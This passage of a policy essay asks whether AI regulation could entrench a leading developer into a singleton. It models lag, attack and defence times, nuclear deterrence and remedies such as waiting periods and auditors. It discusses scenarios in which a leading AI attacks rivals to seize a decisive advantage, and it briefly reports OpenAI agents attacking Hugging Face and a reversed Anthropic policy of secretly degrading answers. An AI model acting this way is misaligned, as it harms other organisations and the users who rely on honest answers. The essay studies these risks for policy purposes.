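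The record since the summer is harder to interpret because OpenAI now also supports mandatory rules. Three explanations are possible, and all could be true. OpenAI may have changed its mind after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, it may prefer one national law to many state laws, or it may have concluded that strict rules are coming and that it should help write them.

### Power without a statute

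The June export controls on Anthropic, the most forceful American action against a frontier developer in 2026, were not based on any of these laws. Anthropic took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone on 12 June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that access resumed the next day.

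Anthropic therefore lost 19 days, or roughly a sixth of a 17-week period for earning back a model's cost, while its competitors could keep selling their existing models. No maximum fine in the three states comes close to that loss. The order also had no published threshold for which models it might cover, so a small company could not have known in advance whether it would be affected.

This kind of power favours companies that get on well with the president, whatever their size. Anthropic did not get on well with him, and the Pentagon had cut it off in February. Officials could give a favoured developer a long lead, without any law to protect it, by suspending its rivals' models and leaving its own alone. Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks fear of such treatment explains why Anthropic's bill makes it so hard for the executive branch to stop a model. But Cimino says the bill would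 not replace the export-control powers that the government used in June.

LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, instead concluded from the incident that the government needs a transparent and legally sound way to deal with dangerous models. It preferred to start from the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published on 4 June. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written, arguing that it overrode too much state law and gave federal agencies too little authority.

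A government with more authority could use it against one company. Bullock concedes that emergency shutdown powers and broad rule-making are the easiest parts of the FRONTIER Act for a hostile president to abuse. Requiring the government to convince a judge makes such abuse harder, but it also slows the response to a real emergency, when a few days might matter.

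## When would a protected lead become dangerous, and which rules would prevent it?

Most rules that protect a leading company only raise its prices and reduce the number of its competitors. Such a rule could help produce a singleton, but several other things would have to go wrong first.

### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, which gives away AI courses and software, described the danger in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), three years before the current dispute. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

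Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen is. A regulator that demands safety will therefore let the public use a model only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while the developer's own staff keep access to the full model. They can retrain it for new tasks, study its internal workings and use it to build the next model faster. Licences also stop newcomers from building a rival. Howard feared that the few groups with full access could become more powerful than any state.

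He limited this claim to a future in which AI becomes extremely powerful. He wrote that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, licences might allow some regulatory capture of a valuable market, but "we can live with it".

Howard's few powerful groups are not yet a singleton. The full chain from a rule to a singleton has six links:

1. The rule delays some of the leader's rivals.
2. The leader's lead over its closest rival grows.
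3. The lead compounds, because the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research.
4. Foreign and open-weight developers fail to close the gap.
5. The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage.
6. Governments, courts and other institutions fail to stop it.

### How strong is each link?

Whether a rule delays rivals depends on what it lets officials do. The American state laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly require paperwork from companies that are already large, so they delay hardly anyone. A licence to train frontier models could delay a challenger indefinitely, and Howard warned that the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei's model for an AI testing agency is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without deciding how many companies may build them. The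 comparison is reassuring only if the AI agency's powers are equally narrow.

Delaying startups doesn't lengthen the leader's lead over the runner-up, which is the lead that matters for a singleton. Suppose a rule delays every startup by a year but delays Anthropic and OpenAI by only a week each. The startups fall further behind, while the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI stays the same. The second link needs a rule that hurts the runner-up more than the leader. A ban on publishing powerful models would do this if the runner-up were an open-weight developer. So would an order suspending only the runner-up's models, like the one that kept Anthropic's newest models offline for 19 days in June 2026.

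Howard's reason for expecting a lead to compound also applies mainly to outsiders. A customer with restricted access can't retrain or study the model, but a rival frontier developer has full access to its own. His mechanism therefore widens the gap between the frontier companies and everyone else. The leader would pull away from the runner-up as well only if its AI sped up research much more than the runner-up's did. That could happen, but leads have stayed short so far.

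Howard himself gives a reason to doubt the fourth link. He argues that AI models will leak despite controls, because a model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy. He also thought that any large company or government could afford to train its own. Training is now much more expensive, but theft remains possible. If Howard is right, strict controls would keep powerful AI from the law-abiding public but not from criminals or rival states, which would be frightening but would not produce a single ruler.

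An American rule also wouldn't delay Chinese developers. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The fourth link would hold if chip controls and better security stopped China from keeping up, or if AI improved so quickly that a six-month lead was enough to win.

Nuclear weapons make the fifth link harder. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed. Countries can disconnect the systems that command these weapons from outside networks. China would probably also have time to respond if superintelligence took months or years to develop, though a sudden breakthrough could take it by surprise.

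To be safe from nuclear retaliation, an attacker has to disable nearly all of its opponent's weapons. If a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attack has an independent 99% chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all 300 is only about 5%. An attacker would do better with a method that worked on all of them together. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, lists the methods that worry some theorists: locating and destroying every weapon at once, disabling command networks, and improving missile defences.

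A company that wanted to rule would also have to overcome its own government, which can seize its computers or cut off their electricity. But officials must notice the danger in time, and Howard expected them to know much less than the companies they regulate. Officials might also take the advantage for themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complained that Amodei's November essay discusses aligning AI at length but never how to align the officials who would control it. *Radical Optionality* leaves broader emergency powers out of its recommendations for a similar reason. It suggests that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

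Multiplying six separate guesses can underestimate the danger, because rapid self-improvement would strengthen all of the last four links at once. In an invented example where each of the six links has an even chance of holding and the links are independent, the whole chain holds one time in 64, or about 1.6%. If instead there is a 20% chance of rapid self-improvement, and each of the last four links holds 95% of the time with it and 39% of the time without it, each link still has about an even chance overall, but the whole chain holds about 4.5% of the time.

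### A rule that changes the lag

In the lag-attack-defence model, the leading AI wins if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag and defence combined. In one case that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out, the attack is slow. It takes 30 days on average (standard deviation 3), while the defence takes 3 days (standard deviation 1) and the lag is 15 days (standard deviation 3). They give no unit, so days are assumed here. The table shows what happens if a rule changes only the lag.

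| Effect of the rule | Average lag | Lag + defence − attack | Chance of a unipolar outcome | The same, with standard deviations tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | −12 | 0.3% | 18% |
| Delays followers by 12 | 27 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Delays followers by 20 | 35 | 8 | 97% | 73% |
| Slows the leader by 5 | 10 | −17 | 0.005% | 10% |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose the inputs to illustrate how their model works, and nobody has measured how much any AI rule lengthens a lag. Still, in the example, a delay of under two weeks could turn a nearly safe situation into an even bet. The last column shows that the same delay matters less to someone who is less sure of the inputs.

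Lengthening the lag changes who wins only if the leader's attack would take longer than the old lag plus the time needed for a defence, but less than the new lag plus that time. Suppose the lag is seven weeks, about as long as the median leading model has stayed ahead on Epoch's index, and a defence takes three days. The leader wins if its attack takes less than 52 days. A rule that adds 12 days to the lag raises this limit to 64 days, so it doesn't change the outcome of an attack that would take a week or a year.

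Someone with very little idea how long an attack would take might consider 1 to 10 days, 10 to 100 days and 100 to 1,000 days equally likely. If they spread their guesses evenly over the logarithm of the attack time, the leader's chance of winning is:

- 57% with no rule
- 60% if a rule delays the runner-up by 12 days
- 75% if a rule delays the runner-up by four months
- 45% if a rule slows the leader by 30 days.

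The model assumes that the leading AI attacks as soon as it can and that people don't intervene, so these results don't estimate the chance of a singleton. On these assumptions, though, the existing lead is a greater concern than a rule that adds a few days to it. A rule that held back the runner-up for months would be a serious danger.

### Why an oligopoly is much more likely

A rule can create an unfair oligopoly, a market dominated by a few firms, as soon as the first link holds, because it delays newcomers while the established firms carry on as before. Under the invented odds above, the chance of this is 50%, compared with less than 5% for a singleton. Each protected firm would also have good reason to resist another's attempt to take control, since it could lose everything, and it would have its own full models, computing power and political allies.

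The oligopoly would do harm even if no singleton followed, because customers would pay more and a few executives would have more political influence. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, computer scientist Andy Konwinski also worries that scientists will be able to reach the frontier only by joining one of a handful of secretive companies. He co-founded Databricks, which sells data and AI tools, so he has a commercial interest in wide access to AI.

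A leader in an oligopoly has fewer rivals to defeat. With an independent 90% chance against each, an AI would defeat both of two rivals 81% of the time, compared with 59% for all of five. Several other developments would make it easier to turn an oligopoly into a singleton:

- One company keeps its best AI for its own research, and the others can't tell how far ahead it is.
- A government suspends the other companies' models or takes those companies over.
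- Attacks become so quick that a lead of a few weeks is enough.
- Someone uses AI to overcome nuclear deterrence.
- Chip shortages or export controls hold back every foreign developer.

### What if there are no rules?

A developer's lead could still grow if every AI law were repealed. Konwinski says that the full cost of training a new frontier model reaches billions of dollars, and that universities can hardly use the best systems built on their own research. Howard also lists market forces that favour large companies. Google, for example, has more data than anyone else, designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres.

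A company can make its own rules to hold back competitors. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could secretly worsen its AI's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski was most troubled that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its to make.

Suppose there is no rule in the slow-attack example, but the leader's greater wealth lengthens the lag by a fifth with each generation of models. After four generations, the lag has grown from 15 days to 31, and the chance of a unipolar outcome has risen from 0.3% to about 83%. A rule that then slowed the leader by 10 days would reduce the chance to about 9%. Regulation can therefore help prevent a singleton or help cause one, depending on which developer it slows most.

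### Which remedy for which link?

| Remedy | Link it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duties only for large companies | Delay to rivals | Misses dangerous models from smaller companies |
| Waiting periods for the most advanced models | Compounding | Takes time from a careful leader, while foreign rivals need not wait |
| Checks on secret internal use | Compounding, failure of institutions | Secrets may leak, and officials gain power |
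| Several licensed auditors | Delay to rivals, failure of institutions | Developers may pick the most lenient |
| Narrow antitrust clearance | Delay to rivals | Companies can't agree on a common pause |
| Expiry dates | Delay to rivals | Useful rules may lapse too |
| Public compute and a research commons | Failure to close the gap, failure of institutions | High spending, and possible help to the leader or to criminals |

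### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want a company's size to determine whether frontier AI rules apply to it. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers. A threshold this high would exempt startups and so reduce the pressure towards concentration.

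They consider training computation a poor substitute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in California's vetoed bill, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. That total is also hard to define, because legislators would have to decide whether it includes failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data.

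Rules for companies can also cover risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm badly, or combine models that are harmless alone but dangerous together. This makes such rules useful against a compounding lead, since a company can speed up its research with models it never sells.

Howard would regulate how people use AI because, he argues, a model can't harm anyone until somebody uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such rules often burden many more people. They write that a bill Texas considered in 2025 might have required a business that advertised a job on social media to produce an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. Rules about customers' uses would also come too late for some dangers. For example, OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

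The main weakness of a size threshold is that a smaller company may build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. This matters more for terrorism than for singletons, because a company that spends less than $1 billion a year is unlikely to lead the field. A large company might also try to stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. But banking regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and this would be easy to spot in such a small industry.

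### Waiting periods and secret internal use

Requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successors would directly slow compounding. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod slowing the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He would also let a qualified agency extend the wait, but officials could use that power to protect a favoured company by making its rivals wait longer.

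Developers could also avoid the wait by improving their models gradually. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that companies often build models by adjusting or combining old ones. A company might improve its research AI in a hundred small steps, none large enough to trigger the wait. The law could instead count the total improvement over several months, but someone would then have to measure it inside the company.

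Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, so outsiders can't yet confirm the six-week delay. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from its 14-day rule. The commentary accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

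A regulator could get the same benefit by requiring confidential reports on internal use and punishing companies that lied in them. Such reports can take little work. *Radical Optionality* estimates that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the underlying order.

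Employees could report what a company left out. SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves catastrophic risks, while a Senate bill from Chuck Grassley would protect people who report any substantial and specific danger to a suitable agency. But anyone who learns a developer's secrets may pass them to a competitor or a spy, and officials who discover how capable an internal model is may want it for themselves. Under Amodei's principles, as Hot Air summarises them, developers could share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators without publishing them. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but not the risk that officials want the model for themselves.

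### Auditors, antitrust and expiry dates

A shortage of auditors can delay a challenger. Suppose 12 developers each need a three-month audit every year, and there are only two auditors, who each do one audit at a time. They can complete eight audits a year, and the four developers left waiting will probably be those with the least money. A third auditor could audit those four. Having several auditors also makes it harder for one company or politician to control the results.

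A regulator could stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor by assigning auditors at random, but it would also have to act on the auditors' findings. Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Private auditors therefore need a competent public agency behind them, which takes time and money to build.

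Developers also need a way to warn each other about dangers without breaking antitrust law. *Radical Optionality* suggests official guidance that allows them to share specific kinds of safety information. The guidance could allow a warning about a new way to steal models, for example, but not a discussion of prices or release dates. Newcomers should receive the same warnings, or the exchange would become another advantage for established firms. Such a narrow permission wouldn't let companies agree to pause together, so they would have to wait for legislation even if they all wanted to stop.

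An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule that has begun to protect the leaders. Without one, the companies that profit from the rule may keep it in force for decades. But Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to *Radical Optionality*, so a useful safety rule might expire just because Congress was too slow to renew it. Each renewal would also give large companies another chance to lobby.

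As a compromise, the power to block or license models could expire while reporting duties remain permanent. An agency could update the thresholds in the meantime. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* notes that DeepSeek's cheap training run would have made this threshold outdated within months.

### Public compute and a research commons

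Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons, where scientists from many institutions could work with frontier models and large amounts of computing power. He acknowledges that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies.

A commons would therefore have trouble catching up with the leader. Konwinski hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards new methods, and they might find a cheaper way to train models. But if they published it, the leader could use it too, with far more chips. The commons would probably be more useful for keeping independent experts in practice, whom a government could consult when a company's claims looked suspicious. Konwinski rejects unconditional openness, and a commons could withhold research that would mainly help criminals.

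### When is it worth slowing the leader?

A careful developer can use its lead to make its AI safer. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company with no lead would have found it much harder to hold back a model.

In the 2013 race model, when fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, cutting the lead by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, raises the risk of disaster from 70% to 80%. In the slow-attack example, cutting a 15-day lag by a third reduces the chance of a unipolar outcome by only 0.3 percentage points, but cutting a 35-day lag by a third reduces it from 97% to about 20%. If a disaster and a unipolar outcome are about equally bad, ten points of added risk is too much for the first reduction but well worth accepting for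 the second. The two models measure leads on different scales, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests leaving a short lead alone and slowing a leader that is far ahead.

A waiting period that exempts safety work does this better than a handicap such as a limit on chips. The leader can spend the wait making its AI safer, and it loses very little if it had planned to do that anyway. Legislators could also tie the wait to the size of the lead, for example with no wait while the leader is less than three months ahead of the runner-up and a longer one as the lead grows. The leader would then have a reason to hide its best model, so the rule would work only if someone could check what the company was using internally.

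Legislators would also have to count foreign developers, because slowing a careful American leader might put a less careful foreign company in front. A careful company that lost first place to a domestic rival would keep some of its influence. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place.
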